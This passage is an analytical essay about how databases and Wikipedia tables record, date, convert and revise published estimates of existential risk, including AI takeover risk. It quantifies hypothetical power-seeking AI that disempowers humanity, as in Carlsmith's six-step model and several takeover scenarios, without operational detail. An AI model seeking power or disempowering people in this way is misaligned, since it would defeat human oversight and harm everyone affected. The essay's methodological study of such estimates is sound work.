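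No one in this sequence was careless, since Aird quoted Leslie's sentence in his notes and both conversions kept the quotation. But anyone who calculates with the estimates will use the numeric column, which leaves out the wording. The same thing happened to Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty", which became 50%, then 51.06%, and then part of an average. Treating lower limits as exact figures understates the risk, so hedge drift here made Leslie and Rees look less pessimistic than they were.

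A compiler could reduce the problem by adding a separate field for the type of number, such as "exact", "at least", "at most" or "range". Someone calculating an average could then exclude the "at least" and "at most" entries or show how much they affect the average.

### Aird's database of nuclear risks

In 2021 Aird made a second collection, limited to nuclear risks. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, the unsigned slides that present it, lists the usual faults of earlier collections. These collections mix time horizons and use only arithmetic means. They also mix different events, such as a state detonating one nuclear weapon and a nuclear war that kills a million people.

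The last fault makes a large difference. The usual alternative is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, which gives more weight to very low estimates. For the eight century figures in the annotated copy, the geometric mean is 10.0% and the arithmetic mean is 18.2%.

The slides describe a proposed living database with suggestions from readers, sorted into categories as before. The main addition is extrapolation, in which the compiler uses stated assumptions to convert estimates of many different events and periods into estimates of a few key quantities, such as the chance per year of any nuclear conflict. The plan also lists weights and a wider choice of summary statistics, both with question marks. The presenter asked the audience whether the extrapolation was "sensible and useful", and whether to multiply whole probability distributions instead of single numbers.

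This is the same approach the annotated copy used for total risk, improved by writing down the assumptions and converting the event as well as the time horizon. Converting the event is much harder. Going from 92 years to 100 takes one assumption about timing, while going from "a nuclear weapon kills someone" to "an existential catastrophe" takes several conditional probabilities, and the estimator may have stated none of them.

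The results soon appeared in another organisation's list. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated various catastrophic risks and tried to persuade each other. Its 2023 article on the nuclear results compared the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from nuclear experts (0.55%) and superforecasters (0.074%) with four earlier figures. The highest, "Aird 2021", is described as an extrapolated median of 1.58% for the contribution of nuclear risk to total existential risk by 2100. The others are 1% from the 2008 survey, 0.1% from Ord and 0.005% from Pamlin and Armstrong.

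The institute says that each forecast is of a slightly different outcome, but it does not mention that Aird's figure is a summary of other people's estimates. Aird had all three of the other earlier sources in his general database, so he probably used at least some of them for the nuclear one, and the table may count them twice. The institute's conclusion that its results are within the range of earlier forecasts is true even without Aird's row, but an average of the column would be more doubtful.

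80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide for people choosing a career, gives the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years only as a range of estimates, 0.005–1%. The low end matches Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, and the high end matches the 2008 survey's. A range like this requires no extrapolation and makes the disagreement obvious, but a single unusual estimate can set either end.

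### Who maintains the original?

Aird thought that his general database needed the same improvements, but he did not plan to make them himself. On its front sheet, he offers to review an improved copy, replace his own version with a link to it, and credit the person who made it. In the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates*, he also offered to have a call and to share the nuclear database and its slides while he was still working on them. He said he would probably pay for the work if it was very good and did not take up too much of his time.

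The last update recorded on the front sheet is from 1 May 2023. The offer was still there in November 2025, but nobody appears to have taken it up and published a successor. There is some demand for one. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, another forum post, reviews the existing attempts at a combined forecast and finds none of them satisfying. It describes the 2022 tournament as the most rigorous, but keeps a much higher estimate of the chance of extinction from AI than the 3% given by the tournament's experts.

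People have continued to use the database since its last recorded update. The forum's list of posts that link to *Database of existential risk estimates* includes one from November 2024 about where its writer was donating, and one from July 2026, more than three years after that update, about thresholds for funding work on existential risk.

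## AI Impacts and the treatment of revised estimates

Aird's database has no recorded update after May 2023, so it doesn't show how the estimators have changed their minds since. AI Impacts, which interviewed Christiano and Shah in 2019, had to deal with changes of mind in two of its own collections.

AI Impacts (2015) based the first, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, on 95 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, had paid two people to gather them. AI Impacts coded each statement as one or both of two dates: the first year in which it implies that such AI is more likely than not to exist, and the last year in which it implies that such AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, while "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. This coding preserves limits,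 unlike the conversions that turned Leslie's "at or above 30%" into 30%. It works less well for a claim like "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD", which is recorded as the year 3000 although the speaker probably had a much earlier date in mind.

AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. After these removals and some additions, the dataset had 65 predictions. The deleted entries are still on a visible sheet, most with an explanation. The dataset is also a rare case of independent coding. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the predictions with Kaj Sotala, released a version without his own "median" dates in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged others to produce theirs. Armstrong and Sotala's median was 2030 both before and after AI Impacts changed the entries, but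 AI Impacts' own coding gave medians of 2033 and 2037. The median therefore depended more on how the compilers read the statements than on which statements they kept.

### The 2023 table

The second collection, AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, is a wiki page last modified on 1 December 2023. Its main author, Jeffrey Heninger, labels it an early draft that may contain errors and says it draws heavily on Aird's database. It has 25 rows for 15 people, including all six individuals with a row on AI in the May 2020 copy of the database. Surveys have a separate page, which fits the rule in the earlier collection.

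The AI Impacts table has columns for estimator, date, what is estimated, probability, source and "Most Recent?". It omits Aird's notes and the question of whether the compiler had properly read the source. As a result, James Fodor's 0.05% appears without his request not to take it very seriously. The table gives Armstrong's three figures from 2014, which were for two different questions, as a range of 33–50%. Aird had pointed out that Buck Shlegeris's "probability of AI-induced existential risk" must mean the probability of a catastrophe, but AI Impacts keeps the original wording.

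A general warning partly replaces the notes. AI Impacts writes that many of the estimators expressed "Knightian uncertainty", which usually means uncertainty nobody can put a number on. AI Impacts applies the term to people who said their figure was quick and dirty, still in development, or different from day to day. It advises readers to treat the estimates as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". The advice is good, but a warning about the whole table doesn't help readers distinguish a number that Christiano made up on the spot from one that somebody worked out over a long report.

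The source listed for one row, a 22% estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, is "Slack channel & private conversation". Readers cannot check the estimate's wording or context, and its inclusion is hard to reconcile with the page's description of the last column, which refers to "public" estimates. But the compilers were probably right to include it and disclose where it came from, because otherwise they would have presented a published figure that they knew Wildeford no longer held.

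### One column for two questions

According to AI Impacts, the "Most Recent?" column records whether a figure is the person's latest public estimate that the compilers know of, and also whether it is a best guess and not a conditional estimate. A row gets a "Yes" only if it passes both tests. These are the rows for four of the estimators, with the probabilities as percentages:

| Estimator | Date | What is estimated | Probability | "Most Recent?" |
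|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced, planning, strategic AI | 5% | No |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2022 | The same | Above 10% | Yes |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | AI-induced existential risk | 50% | No |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2023 | AI coup | 25% | Yes |
| Adam Gleave | 2019 | Significant risk of harm, without AI safety efforts | 60–70% | No |
| Adam Gleave | 2019 | The same, with median safety efforts | 30–40% | Yes |
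| Adam Gleave | 2019 | The same, with best-case safety efforts | 10–20% | No |
| Rohin Shah | 2019 | Things do not go well, without additional work by longtermists | 10% | No |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | AI-induced existential risk | 5% | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | 2021 | Extinction if nobody tries to address problems with AI | 33–70% | No |

The column is most useful for Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Both of his rows describe the same event by the same date, so a reader can see that his estimate at least doubled within about a year.

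For Gleave and Shah, the heading is misleading. All three of Gleave's figures come from the same interview, so none is more recent than the others, and Shah's 2021 estimate has a "No" although it is the newest of his three. In both cases, the "No" means the estimate is conditional. Of the ten "No" rows in the full table, four are older versions of someone's best guess and six are conditional estimates, so readers have to work out which reason applies to each row.

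Filtering by the column is still useful because it leaves 15 "Yes" rows, one for each of the 15 people, so nobody is counted twice. This has little effect on the average. Using the midpoints of ranges and treating limits as exact gives a mean of 32% for all 25 rows and 30% for the "Yes" rows, with medians of 20% and 19%. AI Impacts doesn't calculate an average, which is wise given how much the events differ.

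Andrew Critch's two rows show how conditional estimates can add information without confusing the reader. In 2023 he gave an 80% chance that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. The first estimate is marked "Yes" and the second "No". Together they imply that Critch put the chance of such an effort at 11% or more, because even an effort that removed the risk completely would need to be at least that likely to lower the total from 90% to 80%.

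### Did Shlegeris halve his estimate?

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave the 50% estimate in April 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. He added that he had not written his numbers down since changing his mind about many of the inputs, "so maybe I'm being really dumb".

The 25% comes from a talk that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*. In an introductory note he gives a third figure, a 10–20% chance of AI takeover if AI companies follow the kind of plan he describes and deploy transformative AI within ten years. This is compatible with a 25% chance overall, because the companies might do something riskier. He also writes that his estimate of existential risk from AI used to be much higher.

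The table does not show how much more optimistic Shlegeris became, because its two rows for him describe different events. His estimate fell from 50% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI to 25% for an AI coup, which is only one way such a catastrophe could happen, so part of the fall may come from the narrower question. The changes for Katja Grace and Armstrong are hard to interpret for the same reason. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, went from a 7% chance that "AI destroys the world" to a 19% chance of a bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. Armstrong went from 33–50% for humanity not surviving to 5–30% for a threat to its survival or potential. Two of the four replaced estimates went up and two went down, but only Carlsmith's change is certain not to come partly from a different question.

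### Gleave's three answers

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) gives context missing from his rows. Asya Bergal asked for the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" without a separate AI safety movement. Gleave estimated 60–70%, conditional on somebody creating advanced AI. He said an unconditional probability would be much harder to give because other things could stop humanity from developing AI. He asked whether the conditional estimate was good enough, and Bergal said it was what they were looking for.

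Gleave then guessed that safety work could reduce the figure to 10–20% at best, and to 30–40% if the safety community kept growing at its current pace. AI Impacts gives the 30–40% estimate the "Yes". It is the best choice of the three because it assumes the most likely amount of safety work. But all three figures assume that advanced AI will exist, so by AI Impacts' own definition none of them should have a "Yes".

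The event in Gleave's estimate is a bigger problem than the condition. Earlier in the interview, he said he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out okay even without a safety community. Nobody who expected a 60–70% chance of catastrophe would say that, so "significant risk of harm" must mean something much milder. In AI Impacts' table, which is meant to cover "very bad outcomes", Gleave's flagged estimate is higher than Shlegeris's, although Bergal told Gleave that her group was mainly interviewing people more optimistic than much of the safety community.

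### Christiano's newer numbers

Christiano's only row in the AI Impacts table is his 2019 estimate that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. It has a "Yes". In April 2023, however, he had published a new set of probabilities:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years

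These estimates were not obscure. A forum user charted them in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, which readers were discussing by 8 May. On 13 March, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had already given Christiano's estimate as 10–20%. AI Impacts was still adding estimates at the time, since its table includes Shlegeris's from June. The "Yes" is true only because the definition is limited to estimates "that we are aware of".

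Updating the row would have required choosing among the new figures, because they overlap. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI builds. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% is the sum of the 22%, the 9%, and another 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. A compiler recording one best guess could defend either 22% or 46%, depending on whether "risk from AI" includes harm that people do to themselves during a period of rapid change.

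It is also unclear whether Christiano had changed his mind. The 10% is an expected loss, not a probability, and it follows from a 22% chance of takeover if a takeover destroys about 45% of the future's value, so he could have believed both numbers at once. He also warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. When an estimator's numbers vary this much, a compiler should be slow to describe a second one as a revision.

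### Shah's 5% and 9%

The other doubtful "Yes" is for Shah's 5%. Aird had already written next to this figure, in the May 2020 copy of the database, that he thought Shah had since moved to about 9% because of pessimism about a discontinuous takeoff. AI Impacts took much of its material from this database, but its table omits the 9%.

The 5% arguably fails the other half of the test as well. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, which AI Impacts cites for the figure, Shah first called it unconditional. A little later he said it was conditional on a gradual takeoff, and that he kept forgetting to mention this, mostly because he did not know how likely a discontinuous takeoff was. So the 9% may be the same view with discontinuous takeoff included, rather than a change of mind.

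The host, Lucas Perry, asked whether the risk would rise to 10% with a fast takeoff, and Shah agreed. That answer is difficult to square with the 9%. If d is the probability of a fast takeoff and f is the risk given one, then

9% = d × f + (1 − d) × 5%

With f at 10%, d would have to be 80%, but Shah said on the podcast that his probability for a fast takeoff was not very high. With f at 70%, the figure he had given AI Impacts in 2019, d would be only about 6%. The calculation is rough, since the 70% assumed no extra work by longtermists, but it suggests that Shah accepted Perry's 10% too quickly. A compiler who recorded that exchange as a new conditional estimate would have included a number that doesn't fit Shah's other views.

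Correcting both rows would raise the median of the "Yes" rows from 19% to 22%, whether Christiano's new entry was 22% or 46%.

### Notes or new rows

Aird kept Shah's old number in the estimate column and put the change in a note, whereas AI Impacts gives a revised estimate its own row and uses the last column to show which estimate is current. But Aird also gave Armstrong's 2014 and 2020 estimates separate rows. He seems to have used notes mainly for changes that he found in comments or had to infer.

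Shah's 5% is corrected in a note and, as with other notes, people can copy the number without the correction. Separate rows show the change in the numbers themselves, so a reader can sort by date or compare the two estimates.

But unlike a note such as Aird's, a "Yes" becomes false as soon as the person publishes a new estimate, so someone has to keep checking 15 people's interviews, posts and comments. AI Impacts does not let visitors edit the page, so a reader who noticed Christiano's new figures could not have added them. The table's last recorded edit is from December 2023. In July 2024, Grace edited the wiki's index of pages on the subject, *Existential risk from AI*, which still links to the table.

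A compilation could easily combine the strengths of both methods by giving each row one field for any condition on the estimate, one for the later estimate that replaced it, and one for the date on which someone last looked for a newer one. An entry such as "No newer estimate found as of December 2023" would stay accurate, and a reader in 2026 would know how much checking was left to do.

The right treatment of old estimates also depends on what the compilation is for. The ten-year rule in AI Impacts' first collection would have removed one estimate from each of the four replaced pairs, because all of those changes happened within six years. That rule suits a study of how predictions are distributed, where including two statements by the same person would count that person twice, but it would be a poor rule for a list meant to show how opinion develops.

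### Changing one's mind without a new number

None of these methods works well when someone changes their view without giving a new estimate. Carlsmith came close to this in 2022, when he replaced 5% with "greater than 10%". The entry "0.1+" preserves the lower bound, but the probability he had in mind could be 11% or 40%.

Toby Ord's 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* described how the risks had changed since his book but gave no new probabilities. His row in the AI Impacts table still gives 10% from 2020, with a "Yes". This is literally correct, since he has given no later number, but readers will take it to mean that 10% is still his estimate.

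An estimate can also become outdated without any public statement. Gleave told AI Impacts in 2019 that certain developments would make him more worried, including an intensifying race between the United States and China and better arguments for the risk. He also thought that progress in deep learning was slowing, and gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on the techniques of the time would lead to human-level AI. Given the advances of the next few years, readers have good reason to doubt that he would still say 30–40%. For his entry, the date in the table's second column is a better guide than the "Yes" in the last.

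Withdrawn figures would be harder still to record. The table marks no estimate as withdrawn, and the "Most Recent?" column doesn't cover that case. If Shlegeris had disowned his 50% in 2023 without replacing it, the row would have kept its "Yes" because there was no later estimate. He did express regret, but about tone, writing at the start of his 2023 post that his attitude to the risks in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". A compiler could handle a real withdrawal the way AI Impacts handled deletions in its first collection, by moving the entry to a separate sheet and stating the reason. Deleting the entry would leave readers who had seen the figure elsewhere with no way to find out that its author no longer stood by it.

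### Multiplying steps and adding scenarios

Below the table, AI Impacts describes two "framings", which are ways of arriving at an estimate. The more common one is to break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The example is Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, in which each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
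|---|---|---|
| Advanced, planning, strategic AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
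| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Froolow had found step-by-step breakdowns like this one to be rare in 2022. Small changes to several steps can double such an estimate. If Carlsmith had raised each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, the product would have been 10.3%. AI Impacts gives no breakdown for his later figure of more than 10%, so readers of the page can't tell whether he changed his mind a little about every step or a lot about one.

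According to AI Impacts, Nate Soares of MIRI used the same model and got 77%, 15 times Carlsmith's 5%. If all six steps were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 96% in Soares's estimate and about 61% in Carlsmith's. That disagreement is still large, but it looks much less extreme than the one between the overall estimates.

The other framing is to list possible futures, give each a probability, and add up the bad ones. Wildeford listed 13 scenarios for the period to 2100, and AI Impacts counts five of them as AI risk:

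- 13% for an unaligned AI that takes sole control of the world
- 7% for AI that is broadly aligned with human values, but with a catastrophe from the abuse of animals or digital minds
- 4% for a group of people who use AI to take over the world
- 1% for an unaligned AI that causes human extinction
- 0.2% for a group that takes over with AI and causes extinction in the process

The sum is 25.2%, but the table has 22% because, as AI Impacts explains, Wildeford had changed his estimate in the meantime. The 13 scenarios total 100.5%, a negligible excess that is presumably due to rounding.

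Wildeford's 25% and Carlsmith's 5% differ partly because they cover different events and time horizons. Carlsmith's model covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, which corresponds to the first and fourth items above, or 14%. The other 11.2% comes from what people do with AI. Wildeford's estimate also covers 30 more years. A proper comparison requires the individual scenarios, but the table describes Wildeford's estimate only as "X-risk, including several scenarios", with no end date.

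Both breakdowns also imply unstated conditional estimates. Wildeford gave 22% to a future in which nobody develops very capable AI this century and humanity survives. The scenarios with such AI add up to 78.2%, so his estimate of the risk if it arrives is 25.2/78.2, or about 32%. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by the probability of his first step gives a risk of about 8% if the systems become possible by 2070.

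The two framings can bias estimates in opposite directions. Each extra step can only lower a product, so someone who splits one step into three may get too low an estimate if they forget to make each new step more likely than the original. Each extra bad scenario can only raise a sum, so someone who thinks of a new disaster may get too high an estimate if they forget to take its probability from the others. A method tag in each row would therefore help readers guess in which direction an estimate might be wrong.

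AI Impacts describes the framings only in prose. It names Carlsmith, Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland as users of the six-step model and Wildeford as its example of the scenario method. It adds that several others in the table used similar models and that some people gave a number with no explanation, but it does not name either group. Readers have to open the sources to find out which kind of number the other 11 of the 15 estimators gave.

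## How Wikipedia turns statements about risk into table entries, 2023–2026

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, unlike AI Impacts' table, and people were still adding estimates to it in late 2026. Most of the estimates are in two articles. The article on human extinction has a list covering all causes, and the one on p(doom) has a table covering only AI.

### What happened to the 2008 survey

In October 2021, Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* article still had a table of the 2008 survey's results, covering eight hazards and an overall risk. The heading over the figures, "Estimated probability for human extinction before 2100", gave the event and time horizon for every number. The text above the table described the survey as informal and included a warning to take its results "with a grain of salt".

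Seven other estimates appeared below the table, and editors had already simplified some of them. Martin Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty" became 50%. John Leslie's estimate appeared as a 30% risk over five centuries, "equivalent to around 9% per century". If the risk is constant, 30% over five centuries is about 6.9% per century, and 9% per century would add up to about 38%.

By December 2026 the article had neither the table nor the list. Most of the other estimates are now in the article on human extinction, but the only result from the survey there is the 5% for superintelligent AI. The 19% for all causes and the warning are gone. Aird would probably have welcomed the removal of the 19% but not of the warning, since readers who see the 5% no longer learn that it comes from an informal questionnaire.

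Wikipedia's wording has changed the meaning of some estimates. In 2021, it described Nick Bostrom's 25% as an estimate of existential risk "over the long term". The current article presents it as a probability of "near-term extinction". Both versions cite the same 2002 sentence, in which Bostrom calls it misguided to set "this probability" below 25%. Aird's database lists no time horizon for the estimate. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI has similarly become a one in ten risk of extinction, which is a narrower event.

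### Percentages that nobody gave

The article on human extinction also has figures that the people named almost certainly never stated. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 30 years. It then adds that he estimated a 50–100% chance over the next 150 years. The second period is five times the first, and so are both ends of the range. At least four other entries follow the same pattern:

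| Named source | First estimate | Second estimate | Second period at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, extinction from AI | 10–20% in 30 years | 50–100% in 150 years | 41–67% |
| Holly Elmore, extinction from AI | 15–20% in 1–10 years | 75–100% in 5–50 years | 56–67% |
| *The Economist*, catastrophe from AI | 12% by 2100 | 100% by 2833 | 66% |
| Warp News, global catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 100% by 2500 | 67% |
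| Bill Gates, natural pandemic | 10–15% in 4 years | 65–97.5% in 26 years | 50–65% |

The year 2833 shows that the entries were calculated by simple addition, since 12% per century, counted from 2000, adds up to 100% after 833 years. But probabilities do not add up this way, and at a constant risk the total never reaches 100%. The five entries cite five different outlets, so a Wikipedia editor very likely did the calculation.

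Another entry records Elon Musk's estimate as 20% and those of others, including colleagues of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as anywhere between 10% and 90%. After "in other words", it combines the two into 20–50%. The 50% is apparently the midpoint of 10–90%.

A third entry presents surveys of AI experts as a single series: 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, 5% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The reference for every figure after 2016 is a newspaper article from May 2023, so it cannot be the source of the 2024 figure.

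Wikipedia prohibits original research, meaning claims that don't appear in any published source. It allows routine calculations, such as converting units, if they are obviously correct, but multiplying a probability by five doesn't qualify. The rule suits a list of estimates, but it works only when someone checks the entries.

### A column for photographs but none for the event

The p(doom) table is compiled more carefully, since most of its figures come from something the person said. On 5 December 2026 it had 39 rows, in alphabetical order, with columns for name, image, p(doom), date, notes and reference. The notes column describes the person, for example "American technology journalist". No column specifies the event, time horizon, conditions or method.

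The article's text criticises p(doom) for the same vagueness, so the omission isn't due to ignorance of the problem. The introduction specifies an outcome and a time frame when it cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The table includes such details only where an editor has added a footnote, and only 13 rows have one.

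### From words to percentages

In five rows, the footnotes show that a number stands for a remark that was not a probability, or not the speaker's own:

| Person | What the footnote contains | Figure in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "Worth researching really carefully" | >0% |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | <0.01% |
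| Grady Booch, software engineer | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner | c. 0% |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the funder Open Philanthropy | Little sympathy for anyone under 10% or over 90% | 10–90% |

Altman's figure used to be much higher. In June 2025, *P(doom)* listed it as ">50%", citing a 2016 CNN article that quoted him, with an ellipsis, as saying that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor had evidently read "most likely" as more than half. Aird faced the same choice in 2020 with Frank Tipler's prediction that humanity would be wiped out this century, and left the estimate blank. Leaving Altman's estimate blank would have been right too, because the remark is hard to reconcile with what he has said since.

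The row was gone by August 2025 and later returned with ">0%". It cites MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a podcast interview by Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer. According to MyBusiness' *Sam Altman Talks P(Doom), AI Girlfriends and Future Vision of AGI*, Altman had also criticised asking people to rate doom from one to 100, and said that whatever the number, "it's not zero". The new entry is consistent with his views, but it would also fit any estimate from one in a billion to 99%. The footnote's "big enough to take seriously" is more informative because it at least excludes one in a billion.

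Wikipedia's entry of ">0%" for Hassabis cites a February 2024 interview on the podcast Hard Fork. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, which also covers that interview, paraphrases him as saying that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, so nobody knows, and it is "nonsense to put a probability on it", but that he did know the risk was not zero and deserved careful research. The ">0%" is accurate, but it omits his main point, that he refused to give a number. A blank cell with the quotation next to it would have been better, as in Aird's row for Tipler.

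LeCun's entry has a different problem. It presents a figure of speech as a measurement, and 0.01% does not follow from his comparison of AI with an asteroid impact. The risk that an asteroid or comet causes human extinction by 2100 is about one in a million, according to Wikipedia's own article on the subject. If LeCun thinks AI is less dangerous than that, his entry should be "<0.0001%", a hundred times lower. The comparison also depends on the period. The same article cites a 3–30% chance that a giant asteroid would wipe out humanity within a billion years if people never settle other planets. The 0.01% may come from the TechRadar article in the reference or from an editor.

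Such a conversion can work, as in Booch's row. He compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in a room collecting in one corner, which is so small that any reasonable rounding gives 0%.

Karnofsky's 10–90% comes from an August 2022 post about how people might align transformative AI if someone developed it very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about whether AI would take over in that scenario, meaning anyone who put the probability below 10% or above 90%. The two percentages therefore mark the limits of the opinions he considered reasonable, and his own probability could have been 15% or 80%. They also refer only to an AI takeover in that scenario. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is listed with the same 10–90% but no footnote, so readers cannot tell whether his range means the same thing.

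### Conditions and events in the footnotes

Wikipedia's table lists Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, at 50%. A footnote adds the condition "if artificial superintelligence is created". In Aird's database, this estimate would be on the conditional sheet. In Wikipedia's table, it looks directly comparable to Emad Mostaque's 50%, which comes from a post that reads only "My P(doom) is 50%".

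Readers also need the footnote to Paul Christiano's 50%, which explains that the figure covers any irreversible damage to humanity's future. The footnote also gives about 20% each for human extinction and for an AI takeover. The extinction figure is slightly off, because the 20% in his 2023 restatement was for the death of most humans, which some could survive.

Time horizons matter just as much. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has an entry of ">10%", which seems lower than the 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But according to a footnote, Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within the next decade. If the risk stayed the same in each decade, it would come to more than 65% over a century. Even if the risk changed over time, the two rows would not be comparable.

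The row with the most complete definition is for the developer of the voice-generation site 15.ai, known as 15. On 9 September 2026 he posted a p(doom) of under 1% without saying what event it referred to. The next day he posted that it was the probability of AI making humans extinct by 2100, and that it was low because he expected people to keep finding ways to intervene. The row's footnote gives the event and the time horizon and notes that the estimate accounts for human intervention, which makes it a good model for the other 38 rows.

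Two estimates from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, differ mostly because they cover different events. In 2023 he gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. His entry of 5–50% in Wikipedia's table comes from an interview in October 2026. According to its footnote, the figure depends on the definition of doom and includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. Many of these scenarios need not kill everyone, and AI need only be one cause among several. He may also have become more worried, but the two figures aren't enough to tell. The ends of the 5–50% range apparently belong to different definitions of doom, so it isn't an ordinary range of uncertainty about a single event.

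### What the dates refer to

The date column is new. In March 2026, *P(doom)* had only names, figures and notes, so somebody has since gone through the rows and added dates to 30 of the 39. This was worth doing, because a figure from before ChatGPT means something different from one given in 2026. Unfortunately, at least six of the dates are not those of the statement or of the article that reported it:

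| Row | Date in the table | Date of the statement or article | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 23 May 2025 | 17 May 2011 | Day an editor looked at the page |
| Marc Andreessen | 19 June 2024 | 11 March 2024 | Day an editor looked at the page |
| Benjamin Mann | 22 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | Day an editor looked at the page |
| Toby Ord | 8 October 2023 | 2020 | Date of a later news article |
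| Grady Booch | 7 December 2023 | 12 July 2023 | Day and month swapped |
| Dan Hendrycks | 7 December 2023 | 12 July 2023 | Day and month swapped |

The most misleading entry is for Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. His "c. 5–50%" comes from a 2011 question-and-answer post on LessWrong, but the table makes it look like his opinion in 2025, after 14 years of AI progress he helped bring about.

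In March, the rows for Booch, Hendrycks and Leike all cited the same Fast Company article, published on 12 July 2023. Leike's row had the correct date. The other two had the wrong month, which writing 2023-07-12 as 2023-12-07 explains. The error also affected the footnote for Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. According to the footnote, his ">80%" was up from about 20% "2 years prior", and readers would count those two years back from the wrong month.

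The nine undated rows include those for Eliezer Yudkowsky and the journalist Casey Newton, which both cited the same Fast Company article in March. The rows for Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, are also undated and cited a New York Times article from December 2023. An editor could use these articles to date all four rows in a few minutes.

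Amodei's row seems to give a 2023 estimate a 2025 date. The table lists 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025. That date matches an Axios article whose headline quotes him as saying there is "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". In June 2025, *P(doom)* had the same range with a reference from October 2023. An editor seems to have replaced the reference and kept the old range. If 25% is his latest figure, the table does not show that he has moved to the top of his earlier range.

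### Changed entries and changed minds

AI Impacts gives a revised estimate its own row. On Wikipedia, editors usually overwrite the old figure, and the reason for the change is not visible in the table. Eight of the people who were in the table in June 2025 had different entries by December 2026:

| Person | June 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | >50% | >0% | >0% | Different remark |
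| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 20% | Same article, read again |
| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | 12% | 12% | New statement |
| Geoffrey Hinton | >50% | 10–20%; >50% | 10–20%; >50% | Same interview, second figure added |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 50% | 10–90% | His own post instead of a news article |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% | 70% | 70% | New statement |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% | Same article, read again |
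| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9–99.999999% | 99.9–99.999999% | Second statement added |

Only Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, clearly gave new numbers. Buterin posted in November 2023 that his p(doom) was around 0.1, and the 12% comes from an August 2025 interview. Most of the other changes came from how editors read or chose sources. Someone who used old versions of the table to track opinion would conclude that Bengio became much less worried during 2026, although both of his figures come from one article published in July 2023.

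In that article, Bengio said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent" for a catastrophe. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Somebody had entered the 50% in the table, and the mistake stayed there for at least nine months. An editor could not have calculated Bengio's answer from these two inputs, because multiplying them gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else.

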